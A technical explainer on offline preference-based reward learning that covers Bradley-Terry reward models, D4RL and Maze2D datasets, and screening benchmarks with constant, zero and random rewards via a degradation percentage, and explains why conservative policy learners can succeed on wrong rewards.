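# Benchmarks for learning rewards from preferences with offline data: which datasets are suitable, and how to evaluate open-ended behaviour

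## How a policy is learned from comparisons and recorded data

Offline preference-based reward learning trains an agent when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour and the agent is not allowed to practise. It uses recorded behaviour and a person's judgements about which of two recorded segments is better. One algorithm fits a scoring function to the judgements, and another uses the scores to train a controller on the same recordings. The method is a form of reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers compare such methods on benchmarks, which are shared sets of recordings, tasks and scoring rules.

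### States, rewards and policies

In one test task used in this field, an agent pushes a ball through a flat maze. The *state* is the situation at one moment, here four numbers for the ball's position and velocity along the two axes. The *action* is the force the agent applies along each axis. A simulator computes the next state, the agent acts again, and the resulting sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*.

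The *reward* is a number for each step. In the maze it grows as the ball gets closer to a fixed goal. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is usually slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in every state. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard formulation, in which the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return. This formulation takes the reward as given, so somebody has to supply it.

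### Why comparisons came to stand beside demonstrations

A designer can write the reward for the maze in one line, but a reward for driving is harder to write. A good driver keeps a safe distance, avoids pedestrians and the kerb, holds a reasonable speed and does not change lanes too often, and a reward function would need an exact weight for each of these. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) remarked that they could both drive competently but did not trust themselves to write such a function. People teach driving by demonstrating it. Learning a task by watching an expert is called *apprenticeship learning*. Its simplest form is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to copy the expert's recorded actions and uses no reward.

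Abbeel and Ng inferred a reward instead. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as whether the car has just hit another. Their algorithm finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains the best policy for those weights, and repeats. It stops when no choice of weights gives the expert a lead larger than a small tolerance. Some mixture of the policies found then accumulates almost the same features as the expert, and so earns almost the same return under the expert's reward, whatever its weights are. However, Abbeel and Ng noted that the algorithm may never recover that reward. The same gap between a good policy and a correct reward affects the benchmarks discussed below.

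Learning from demonstrations also requires someone who can perform the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not demonstrate it, such as moving a robot with many joints and a non-human body. The researchers showed people two video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and in some domains people found comparing clips easier than giving each an absolute score. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

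That system worked online, meaning that the agent kept acting while it learned. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes a repeated cycle of four phases: the current policy collects trajectories, a labeller compares pieces of them, an algorithm fits a reward to the answers, and the policy trains on that reward. This cycle requires either a setting where a half-trained policy can run safely or a faithful simulator. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, removed this requirement by showing the labeller old recordings. They call their method Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL). An earlier workshop draft, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), called it OPAL.

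### From pairs of recordings to a reward

Learning starts from an *offline dataset*, a fixed set of recorded states and actions that the learner cannot add to. The recordings can show random behaviour or a mixture of attempts at other tasks, and they need not come from an expert.

OPRL first cuts trajectories into short *segments* and forms pairs. A researcher can draw the pairs at random or use an algorithm to look for informative ones. A person, or a program standing in for one, then judges which segment in each pair is better or that they are equal. This judgment is the pair's *preference label*. Christiano and colleagues also let people mark pairs as incomparable, and discarded those pairs.

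The next step fits a *reward model*, usually a neural network, that gives each state or state-action pair a score. Adding up the scores over a segment gives the segment a total. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects these totals to the labels. For segments A and B with totals R(A) and R(B), it sets

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Suppose the reward model gives segment A a total of 3 and segment B a total of 2. Then exp 3 ≈ 20.1 and exp 2 ≈ 7.4, so the predicted probability that the labeller prefers A is 20.1 / 27.5, or about 0.73. Training compares this prediction with the actual label using the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that label. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. In the second case, training lowers A's total and raises B's, eventually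 making B's the higher of the two. A tie counts as half a vote for each segment, which favours equal totals.

The formula uses only the difference between the totals. Totals of 103 and 102 give the same 0.73, much as an Elo prediction depends only on the gap between two chess players' ratings. Adding a constant to every step's score therefore changes no prediction when the segments have equal length, so the labels do not determine the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training a policy on them. Because the zero point is undetermined, subtracting a reward model's scores from the true rewards is not enough to check the model.

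The Bradley-Terry model only approximates how people answer. It implies that mistakes become extremely rare as the reward gap between two segments widens, but labellers sometimes press the wrong button even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random. In the worked example, this assumption lowers the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.71, and it caps every prediction at 0.95. Recorded data adds another difficulty because two segments usually start in different places. A clip of the ball idling beside the goal may earn more reward than a clip of it steering well from the far corner, and a person might reasonably prefer either. Shin and colleagues suspected a similar problem in their medium-sized maze, where the destination matters more than the path.

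Once fitted, the reward model scores every transition in the dataset, most of which no labeller saw. In the smallest maze, Shin and colleagues trained a reward model on 15 comparisons and then applied it to a million recorded steps. A policy can be learned from the scored data as from any other dataset with rewards.

### Learning without leaving the recordings

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy using only an offline dataset, and the algorithm that does this is called the *policy learner*. It tries to improve on the recorded behaviour, so it must estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which is difficult.

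Many algorithms estimate a value Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s. They move each estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over every action a′ available there, whether or not the dataset contains it. Say the ball stands at a junction. The recordings include pushes to the left and to the right, each truly worth about 5. No recording includes a push into the wall, which is worth 1, but the network has no data on it and guesses 9. The maximum picks the 9, passes it back to the preceding states, and the policy learns to head for the wall. An online agent would try the push, watch the ball stop and correct the estimate. An offline learner never gets that correction. Nor do such errors cancel out, since the maximum favours whichever guess is too high. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex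 Action Correction* (2025) describes the outcome as gross overestimation, with policies that exploit value which does not exist.

Small mistakes also carry the agent into states that the recordings do not cover, where it makes more mistakes. This is an example of *distributional shift*, in which the trained policy meets situations distributed differently from its training data. Levine and colleagues illustrate the problem with behaviour cloning, where the best possible bound on the number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length even if every recorded action is optimal. If the learner could visit new states and receive correct actions for them, the bound would grow only in proportion to the length. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, the growing terms in the two bounds are 100 mistakes and 1 mistake.

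Policy learners therefore stay close to the recorded data. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists several ways to do this. Some algorithms constrain the policy to resemble the one that collected the data. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) keeps its value estimates deliberately low. Others are variations on behaviour cloning. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), the policy learner behind most of the OPRL results, is close to these because it copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out well. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) is another common choice. This caution is necessary, but it means the dataset shapes the final policy directly as well as through the reward.

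### D4RL's datasets and scores

Most experiments in offline RL use *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of tasks that each pair a dataset, typically of about a million steps, with a simulator. Researchers train a policy on the dataset alone, then test it by running it in the simulator.

In the best-known tasks, a simulated robot (HalfCheetah, Hopper or Walker2d) earns reward mainly for moving forward. Each dataset is named after the robot and the source of the recordings, as in "hopper-medium-replay".

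| Ending of the name | Source of the recordings |
|---|---|
| random | An untrained policy with random parameters |
| medium | A policy whose training stopped early; one million steps |
| medium-replay | Everything the learning agent stored on its way to the medium level; roughly 100,000 to 200,000 steps |
| medium-expert | Equal parts expert and weaker behaviour; two million steps |
| expert | A fully trained policy |

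Elsewhere in the collection, as in "maze2d-medium", "medium" refers to the size of the maze and not to the agent's skill. A planner collected the maze data by moving the ball to a series of randomly chosen locations, so the ball was not heading for the goal used in testing. To travel from A to C, a learner may have to combine a recorded path from A to B with another from B to C, which Fu and colleagues call *stitching*.

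Returns differ hugely in size between tasks, so D4RL reports a normalised score:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

A policy that acts at random scores 0 and the expert scores 100. On HalfCheetah the expert's return is 12,135, and the published scores imply a random return of about −280, a gap of 12,415. Behaviour cloning on the medium dataset reached a return of 4,196, which is 4,476 above random, so its score is 36.1. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 100. The expert for the three bodies is an agent trained by online RL, while the expert for Maze2D is the hand-written controller that collected the data.

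Scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable. In their main comparison of ways to choose queries, Shin and colleagues define 100 as the return of a policy trained offline on the true reward, so their 93.5 on the smallest maze is not a D4RL score. According to *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026), D4RL is still the default benchmark, but its original datasets depend on software that nobody maintains. Younis and colleagues regenerated its tasks for a newer library and kept the scoring formula. However, their Point Maze sends the ball to varying goals and uses different reference returns, so its scores are not comparable with published Maze2D results. Minari's separate locomotion datasets also use stronger experts, by a factor of 1.34 on HalfCheetah, which makes a score of 100 harder to reach.

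### What the final score measures

All these scores require a *true reward*, which the benchmark's designers wrote. In preference learning, the designers hide it from the reward learner and use it for scoring. They can also use it to label comparisons, with a program that always prefers the segment with the higher total true reward. A task with such a reward is a *fixed-reward task*, and reaching the goal in Maze2D is an example.

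An *open-ended task* has no agreed reward for scoring a policy. Someone describes the desired behaviour, and people judge whether the agent does it. For example, Shin and colleagues taught the ball to circle an open maze counter-clockwise, using recordings of travel between random points. No segment of those recordings contained a full circuit. The distinction goes back to Christiano and colleagues, who evaluated some behaviours "quantitatively", by a known reward, and others "qualitatively", by asking a person how well the agent met a goal stated in plain language. They noted that the cases without a known reward are the ones where learning from preferences would be useful in practice.

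On either kind of task, the benchmark is meant to test the reward model but usually measures the final policy, which can score poorly even when the reward model is perfect. When Fu and colleagues gave offline RL algorithms the true reward on maze2d-medium, CQL scored 5.0 and AWR 7.6, while behaviour cloning, which ignores reward, scored 30.3.

A good score can also be misleading, because on some datasets a policy does well even when its reward is wrong. Shin and colleagues concluded that high performance on many D4RL tasks does not reliably show that the learned reward is better. For this reason, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) avoids D4RL in its main experiments. It instead uses the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated bodies, with recordings of an agent exploring without any task reward.

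## What a suitable dataset must have, and how to test for it

Either the dataset or the policy learner can stop the final score from reflecting the quality of the learned reward, so a suitable dataset has to meet five requirements. Two of them concern the reward itself, and researchers can test these before collecting any preference labels.

### Five requirements

On a suitable dataset, policies trained on uninformative rewards must do badly. Otherwise, good and bad reward models are hard to tell apart. Shin and colleagues compared five ways of choosing which pairs to label, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. On hopper-medium, all five scored between 89 and 94, but a policy trained on a constant reward scored about 104, based on their published returns. On maze2d-medium, the five scores ranged from 44 to 86, while policies trained on constant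 or zero rewards scored below 0. Maze2d-medium can therefore show differences between methods that would hardly appear on hopper-medium.

Training a policy on the dataset with the true reward must work well, or even a perfect reward model will get a poor score. Beating a random policy is too weak a standard. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained two cautious policy learners, ATAC and PSPI, on simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection. On some tasks, such as opening a drawer and closing a box, ATAC or PSPI did worse with the true reward than behaviour cloning, which uses no reward. Li and colleagues suspected overfitting, or the difficulty of planning over many steps. Whatever the cause, a benchmark with this problem can't show that one reward model is better than another.

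The dataset must contain every part of the wanted behaviour, but it need not show the whole behaviour in sequence, because stitching can join the parts. No choice of reward can make up for a missing part. Li and colleagues state a standard form of this condition. Let d(s, a) be the share of the best policy's steps that take action a in state s, and let μ(s, a) be the share of recorded steps that do so. The ratio d(s, a) / μ(s, a) must be finite everywhere. Suppose the best policy spends 1 per cent of its steps turning left at one junction. If one recorded step in 10,000 shows that turn, the ratio is 100, and the learner has a few examples. If no recorded step shows it, the ratio is infinite. The condition does not require the recordings to come from one source or to cover every state.

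One of Shin and colleagues' tasks depends on this kind of coverage. The ball must reach a goal in the medium maze without entering a forbidden region in the middle, and the learned policy took a longer route around it. If every recording had crossed the region, the labels could still have marked crossing as bad, but the policy learner would have had no detour to learn from.

A dataset that lacks certain states also lacks the comparisons needed to learn their rewards. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of very small diagnostic tasks, includes a tree in which the expert always walks to the best end point. The learner starts on a different branch, where one end point is worth +1 and the other −1. The expert's demonstrations contain neither. Of the algorithms that Freire and colleagues tested, only the one that learned from preferences succeeded, because it could collect and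 compare its own attempts. An offline learner with only the expert's recordings would have had no such pair to present for comparison.

A labeller must be able to judge from short segments which one is better. In a maze that gives a reward only at the goal, any two segments that miss the goal have the same total, so a program that labels by total reward can only call them equal. Dense rewards reduce this problem but don't remove it. Shin and colleagues tested how often their reward models picked the right segment in pairs kept out of training, where guessing would be right half the time. After ten rounds of randomly chosen pairs, the models were right 87 per cent of the time in the smallest maze and 69 per cent in the medium one. This fits their suspicion that segments reveal little when the destination matters more than the path, although the medium maze's larger size could also explain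 the drop. Segments from the medium maze were still informative, since choosing pairs on which several reward models disagreed raised accuracy there to 78 per cent.

The last requirement is a measurable outcome. A fixed-reward task needs a simulator as well as its true reward, because researchers can train a policy on recordings alone but must run it to see how it behaves. An open-ended task needs a substitute for the true reward, such as the number of steps on which the behaviour occurs or people's judgements of it. Without one, researchers can show a convincing video but cannot tell which of two methods did better.

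### Tasks that a constant reward can solve

The idea of testing a benchmark with an empty reward comes from earlier work on imitation. DERAIL has two tasks, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, each with three states and a ten-step limit. The agent can move back and forth between two of the states until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode. In EarlyTerm+ every state gives a reward of +1, so the best policy keeps the episode going. In EarlyTerm− every state gives −1, so the best policy ends the episode as soon as it can.

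An imitation learner can match the expert on EarlyTerm+ by inferring the same positive reward everywhere, without learning anything about the expert. That reward fails on EarlyTerm−, where any constant negative reward would work. Freire and colleagues ran three published implementations of one imitation algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third showed the opposite pattern. The results depended on whether an implementation's rewards tended to be positive or negative. If they had been tested only on EarlyTerm+, two of the three would have appeared to learn the task.

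Freire and colleagues adapted the example from a 2018 paper by Kostrikov and colleagues, who had traced the bias to code that wrongly gives end states a value of zero. DERAIL turned the example into a design rule called *isolation*, which says each task should test one thing so that the cause of a failure is clear. Pairing the tasks helps with this because a bias that improves results on one task worsens them on the other.

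The pair also exposed a flaw in the preference-learning implementation that Freire and colleagues tested. It compared segments of equal length, but every step in EarlyTerm+ is worth +1, so all such segments have the same total and the labels contain no information. The reward network therefore kept its random initial values. Across 15 runs, the learner sometimes reached the expert's score and sometimes did no better than random, depending on those values.

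Shin and colleagues cited DERAIL as evidence that hiding the rewards of a standard RL task does not make it a test of reward learning. They noted that a constant reward of +1 or −1 is often enough for imitation. The risk is greater with offline data, because policy learners stay close to the recorded behaviour. Shin and colleagues checked for this problem by overwriting the rewards in existing datasets rather than designing new pairs of tasks.

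### The screening procedure

Li and colleagues similarly recommend training each offline RL algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to separate the performance it gains by pursuing reward from the performance it would get from the data anyway. Neither group ran every useful comparison, but together their experiments suggest the following procedure.

1. Choose the policy learner that the later experiments will use, and fix the length of training and the number of runs.
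2. Make four copies of the dataset that differ only in their rewards: the true reward, zero at every step, the dataset's average reward at every step, and a random number between 0 and 1 at every step.
3. Train a policy on each copy.
4. Train another policy by behaviour cloning, and add one that acts at random.
5. Run all six policies in the simulator and score them by the true reward.

The dataset passes if the policy trained on the true reward does well and the other five do clearly worse.

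The zero and constant rewards may look interchangeable, but they are not when some recordings end early. Shin and colleagues trained AWR on hopper-random, where an episode stops when the robot falls. The true reward gave a return of 123.3, zero gave 29.1 and the constant gave 129.8. A screen that used only zeros would have found a large drop and passed the dataset. The constant reward, which knows nothing about moving forward, beat the true one. (The next section explains how.)

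Random rewards are also worth testing, because a badly fitted reward model is more likely to produce noise than a constant, and the policy learner may respond differently to the two. Behaviour cloning shows how much copying alone achieves. AWR with zero rewards reduces to behaviour cloning, so a mismatch between their results suggests a fault in the code. The random policy provides a low reference score, though other policies can score lower. In the medium maze, the random policy scored 44.8, while AWR scored 34.5 with zero rewards and 30.5 with the constant reward.

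Nothing except the rewards should change between copies of the dataset. In the wrong-reward copies for the hopper and walker2d tasks, however, Li and colleagues also had to delete the recorded steps in which the robot falls, because those steps reveal how episodes end. To measure the effect of the deletion alone, they also trained on the true reward with those steps removed. ATAC and PSPI gave similar results with and without the steps, but IQL and CQL did significantly worse without them. Without this control, a reader could have attributed that drop to the wrong rewards.

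Li and colleagues tuned settings separately for each dataset and each kind of reward, and picked those that scored best on the true task. A test of suitability should do the same, because it needs to measure how well an agent can do when trained on a wrong reward. Tuning for the true reward alone would lower the scores of agents trained on wrong rewards and make the dataset look more suitable than it is.

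The result of the screen can depend on the number of runs. With random-number rewards on hopper-medium-expert, PSPI averaged 101.1 over the two runs that Li and colleagues used for tuning, but 58.8 over ten new runs with the same settings. The dataset clearly fails the screen with the first average, but the second is inconclusive. Shin and colleagues averaged only three runs per condition in their screen, and their table does not show how much the runs varied.

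### The degradation percentage

Shin and colleagues reduce the comparison to one number. Write T for the return with the true reward. Take three other returns: with the constant reward, with the zero reward, and from the random policy. Call the best of the three B and the worst W. Then

degradation = 100 × max(T − B, 0) / (T − W).

The column headed "random" must show results for a policy that acts at random, because its figures are the same for every policy learner. The heading is easy to misread as meaning random rewards.

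On maze2d-umaze, the smallest maze, AWR scored 104.4 with the true reward, 56.5 with the constant reward and 55.0 with zero reward, while the random policy scored 49.5. The true reward therefore beat the best alternative, the constant reward, by 47.9 points and the worst, the random policy, by 54.9. The degradation is the first gap divided by the second, or about 87 per cent.

The appendix of the same paper repeats the screen for three more policy learners: CQL and two others called BCQ and BEAR. There the formula has a different denominator, the size of the true-reward return:

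degradation = 100 × max(T − B, 0) / |T|.

For BCQ in the smallest maze, the returns are 104.2 with the true reward, 36.5 with the constant reward, 41.8 with zero reward and 49.5 for the random policy. The shortfall is 104.2 − 49.5 = 54.7. Dividing this by 104.2 gives the published 52.5 per cent. The main text's formula instead divides it by 104.2 − 36.5 = 67.7, which gives about 81 per cent. Most of the large difference between the published figures for AWR (87 per cent) and BCQ (52.5 per cent) therefore comes from the change of formula.

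| Policy learner, maze2d-umaze | True | Constant | Zero | Random policy | Main-text formula | Appendix formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWR | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3% | 45.9% |
| BCQ | 104.2 | 36.5 | 41.8 | 49.5 | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| CQL | 83.4 | 46.0 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 75.0% | 40.7% |
| BEAR | 66.6 | 44.8 | 59.7 | 49.5 | 31.7% | 10.3% |

With BEAR and a pass mark of 20 per cent, the smallest maze passes under the main-text formula but fails under the appendix formula, even though the returns are the same.

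The appendix formula has a serious defect because it depends on the return's zero point, which is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every return in the AWR row changes neither the ranking nor the gaps, but it lowers the appendix figure from 45.9 to 23.4 per cent. The main-text figure stays the same. The appendix formula also inflates small differences when the true-reward return is close to zero. On halfcheetah-random, BCQ earned −0.6 with the true reward and −1.5 with the constant reward. The published degradation is 133.9 per cent, although the difference is less than one point on a task where D4RL's expert earns 12,135. The main-text formula gives 0.3 per cent.

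That formula has a weakness, because its result depends on W, which has no bearing on whether an uninformative reward is good enough. If the true reward earned 52 and all three alternatives earned 50, the degradation would be 100 per cent, even though the gap might be noise. A single alternative with a very low return would shrink the percentage. It is safer to publish the returns themselves, with their spread across runs, and to treat the percentage as a summary.

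### Positive data bias

Li and colleagues measure something that looks like the reverse of degradation. A dataset has a *positive data bias* if policies that stay within it also do well on the true task. To estimate the bias, they train one policy learner on three wrong rewards: zeros, random numbers, and the true reward with its sign reversed. Let J* be an estimate of the best achievable return and J the worst of the three results. Then

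estimated bias = J* / max(J* − J, 0).

Suppose J* is 100 and the policy learner scores 90 with zero rewards, 85 with random rewards and 75 with the reversed reward. The estimate uses the worst score, so it is 100 / (100 − 75) = 4. It would be 1 if the worst score were 0, 20 if it were 95, and infinite if it equalled J*. Li and colleagues obtained infinite values for hopper-expert and walker2d-expert using ATAC. Like the appendix formula for degradation, this ratio depends on where zero lies on the score scale.

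They use the worst result because their theory defines the bias by the largest loss that any reward in a given class can cause. The estimate can be too high because they try only three rewards, and another in the class might cause a larger loss. It can also be too low if the policy learner trains badly for reasons unrelated to the reward.

Shin and colleagues instead use the best uninformative result, which shows whether a method that learned nothing can score well on the dataset. This is what a benchmark designer needs to know. Li and colleagues measure how much damage a wrong reward can do. The two measures can disagree. If, in the invented example, a constant reward scores 88, a random policy scores 0 and the true reward reaches 100, the main-text degradation is (100 − 90) / (100 − 0), or 10 per cent. If the reversed reward then scored 10 instead of 75, the estimated bias would fall from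 4 to 1.1, which is close to no bias, but the degradation would stay at 10 per cent because it ignores the reversed reward. The dataset would be as unsuitable as before, since a reward of all zeros would still score 90.

A high bias is therefore good evidence against a dataset, because it means that every wrong reward did well, including the zero reward. But a low bias is only weak evidence in favour, since the reversed reward alone may have caused it. The reversed reward is still worth running, because if it does badly where the zero reward does well, the policy learner is responding to reward. The dataset may then suit a study of misleading rewards, even though it cannot be used to show that a method has learned anything.

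### Where to set the threshold

Shin and colleagues accepted datasets with a degradation above 25 per cent in their 2021 draft, and lowered the threshold to 20 per cent in the 2023 paper. In both versions, they explain that the threshold should leave a learned reward enough room to improve on an uninformative one. They don't derive either number from the variation between runs or from the size of the differences a comparison would need to detect.

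The formula changed along with the threshold. The draft divided by |T| throughout, and the published paper kept that version only in its appendix. The AWR returns are identical in both, yet halfcheetah-random fell from 539.1 per cent to 20.0, which would have missed the old threshold. It was counted as passing the new one, although the printed returns give 19.98 per cent and the stated rule requires more than 20. The same five datasets passed in both years, and each time the lowest reported score among them was exactly at the threshold (in 2021 this was kitchen-complete, a robot-arm task, at 25.0 per cent). A dataset near the threshold, on either side, should be tested with more runs before anyone relies on it.

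A low percentage is also ambiguous, because the uninformative rewards may have done well or the policy learner may have failed with the true reward. In the medium maze, BEAR earned 18.6 with the true reward, 22.5 with zeros, 29.8 with the constant and 44.8 when the policy acted at random. The formula gives a degradation of 0 per cent, as it would for a dataset on which any reward produces an expert. AWR, however, earned 134.6 with the true reward on the same recordings, with a degradation of 86 per cent. BEAR's result is therefore no evidence about whether the reward matters in that maze, because BEAR failed even with the true reward.

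The same ambiguity can be present even when the verdict is correct. On halfcheetah-expert, AWR has a degradation of 0 and BEAR, by the appendix formula, 0.5 per cent. AWR earned only 467.8 with the true reward, so its degradation can't be interpreted. BEAR earned 11,329 with the true reward and 11,269 with the constant, both near the expert's level, so one can conclude that the reward hardly matters. Anyone using the screen should therefore first compare the true-reward return with that of behaviour cloning and, where possible, a second policy learner, and compute the percentage only if the true-reward return is good.

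Even then, the result depends on both the dataset and the policy learner. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, when the reward is uninformative, AWR loses about 5 per cent by the main-text formula and CQL loses about 73 per cent. Both do reasonably well with the true reward, earning 4,138 and 5,603 respectively. Screening a dataset with one policy learner therefore doesn't establish that it is suitable for a comparison that uses the other.

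## Why a policy can do well on a wrong reward

The screen can show that a policy succeeds without a useful reward, but not why. The simplest cause is copying. A designer needs to know which cause is responsible, because changing the recordings removes some causes but not others.

### Copying the recordings

AWR trains in two steps. It first fits V(s), an estimate of the average return that the recordings achieve from state s. It then trains the policy to reproduce the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that led to a better return than V(s). In *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019), the weight on an action a recorded in state s is

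weight = exp((R − V(s)) / β),

where R is the return that followed the action, and β is a positive setting. A smaller β favours good actions more strongly. The difference R − V(s) is the action's *advantage*. The policy π then maximises the average, over all recorded steps, of

weight × log π(a | s).

Suppose the recordings contain two actions in the same state, one followed by a return of 6 and the other by a return of 4. V(s) is 5, so with β = 1 the weights are exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(−1) ≈ 0.37. The policy imitates the first action about seven times as strongly as the second.

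Shin and colleagues work out what happens when every reward is zero. All returns are then 0, so V(s) is 0 in every state and so is every advantage. Each weight becomes exp(0) = 1, and the objective reduces to the average of log π(a | s), which is the objective of behaviour cloning. In the example, the policy would now choose each action half the time.

A policy that accurately copies an expert's recorded behaviour performs like the expert, even without a reward. Shin and colleagues give this as the reason trivial rewards often lead to expert performance on expert-only datasets. They extend the argument to algorithms such as BCQ, which estimate the values of actions but keep the policy close to the one that collected the data. If the recordings mix good and bad behaviour, a policy that copies them reproduces the mixture, and the learner needs a reward to distinguish the good behaviour from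 the bad.

Copying does not explain how a policy could do much better than the recordings it was trained on. On hopper-random, AWR scored more than four times as high with a constant reward as with zero rewards, so the constant must have given it some information about the task.

### What the length of an episode reveals

That information comes from how long the episodes last. Take a state from which half the recordings run for 100 more steps, until the robot falls, and the other half run for 1,000 steps, until time runs out. If every step earns +1, the undiscounted returns are 100 and 1,000. V(s) is their average, 550, so the advantages are −450 and +450. With β = 450, AWR assigns these weights:

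| Reward at every step | Return, short episode | Return, long episode | Weight, short episode | Weight, long episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.72 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −100 | −1,000 | 2.72 | 0.37 |

The policy mostly imitates the recordings in which the robot stays up when the constant is positive, and the falls when it is negative. Discounting narrows the gap in returns but does not close it. With the positive constant and γ = 0.99, the return is 63.4 for a fall and 100.0 for a recording in which the robot stays up. Shin and colleagues, who pointed out this leak, describe the weight as proportional to the episode's length, but under their formula it grows exponentially.

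For the hopper, staying up is a large part of the task. Li and colleagues give its true reward as +1 for each step the robot stays up, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. A positive constant reward matches the +1 term. HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so a constant reward has almost no advantage over zeros there. On halfcheetah-random, AWR returned −49.4 with the constant reward and −48.3 with zeros. Random rewards between 0 and 1 can also favour staying up, because they average 0.5 per step and longer episodes collect more of them.

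*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes the same two effects in imitation learning. It calls them *survival bias*, which positive rewards encourage, and *termination bias*, which negative rewards encourage. As a remedy, *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), the paper behind DERAIL's early-termination tasks, treats the end of an episode as a state that lasts forever and learns a reward for that state too. If the end state earns the same constant as every other state, the leak disappears. In the example with γ = 0.99, the short episode earns 63.4 before it ends and 36.6 afterwards, which adds up to 100, the same as the long episode.

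The leak is a particular problem for rewards learned from preferences, because the labels don't determine the reward's zero point. Two reward models can fit the labels equally well even if one scores every step between 0 and 1 and the other between −1 and 0. If an episode ends when the robot falls, the first model favours long episodes and the second favours short ones. The final policies may then score very differently, although neither model has learned more from the labels. Rescaling the learned rewards to a mean of zero gives both models the same offset, but that offset may not suit the task.

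### Learning to avoid the unknown

Episode length is not the whole explanation. Li and colleagues trained ATAC on hopper-medium with the reward reversed, so nearly every step spent upright counted against the policy. If only episode length mattered, the hopper should have learned to fall at once, but it stayed up for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000. Copying does not explain the result either, because the recorded episodes averaged 457 steps and a behaviour-cloned policy stayed up for 541.

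Their explanation rests on *pessimism*, the practice of giving low value estimates to actions about which the data say little. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts it with the usual strategy in online RL, which raises the estimates for unfamiliar actions so that the agent tries them and learns from the outcome. An offline agent cannot try anything, so a pessimistic algorithm lowers those estimates instead:

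estimated value = reward + estimated value of what follows − penalty.

The penalty grows with uncertainty. One common choice is b/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in that state and b sets the penalty's strength. Suppose b is 1, one action appears 100 times with an average outcome of 5, and another appears once with an outcome of 5.5. The adjusted values are 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 and 5.5 − 1 = 4.5, so the algorithm chooses the first action.

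Few datasets cover every possible behaviour. *A Tutorial* (2025) gives the example of driving data, which usually cover only what human drivers do. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a pessimistic algorithm can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if coverage of other policies is poor.

The penalties still apply when the reward is wrong. If the reward is zero everywhere, only the penalties distinguish one action from another, so the learner favours actions that keep the agent in familiar situations. Li and colleagues call this tendency the *survival instinct*. It takes the whole future course of an episode into account, whereas behaviour cloning picks recorded actions one at a time and can follow them to a point where the recording stops.

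### The key and the lava

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference in a small grid world. An agent starts in the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and can move forward, turn left or turn right. It receives +1 for reaching a key, −1 for touching lava, and −0.01 for every other action until it has the key. An episode lasts at most 20 steps, and the agent can stay at the key for the rest of the episode without penalty.

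The dataset contains 500 episodes. In 100 of them, all identical, the agent takes the best route to the key. In the other 400, also identical, it enters the lava, and the recording stops there.

Behaviour cloning takes the most frequent action in each state, which leads it into the lava for a return of −1.19. The pessimistic learner, PEVI, reaches the key and gets the best possible return, 0.92. It gets the same return when zeros, random numbers or the reversed reward replace the true reward.

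PEVI works backwards from the last step. If no recording contains a state at a given time, PEVI gives that state a value below the lowest possible return. The lava recordings stop early and contain no action after the lava, so PEVI gives this very low value to whatever follows it. The key recordings run to the end of the episode, where the value is 0.

Suppose the two routes separate at step 5, where one enters the lava, and b is 1. Using the published formulas, PEVI's estimates at that point would be roughly as follows.

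| Reward in the dataset | Enter the lava | Go on to the key |
|---|---|---|
| True | −32 | −0.6 |
| Zero | −16 | −1.6 |
| Random, 0 to 1 | −16 | 6.4 |
| Reversed | −16 | −2.6 |

The reversed reward gives +1 for entering the lava and -1 for reaching the key. This difference of 2 is small compared with the penalty for entering a state where the recordings stop, so the reward could change the decision only if the penalty were much smaller.

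Li and colleagues built this example to show the mechanism clearly. The data contain the complete best route, and the only other route ends early. If the data had also included a third route that wandered harmlessly until time ran out, a learner trained on a wrong reward could have followed that one instead.

### The constrained problem behind the behaviour

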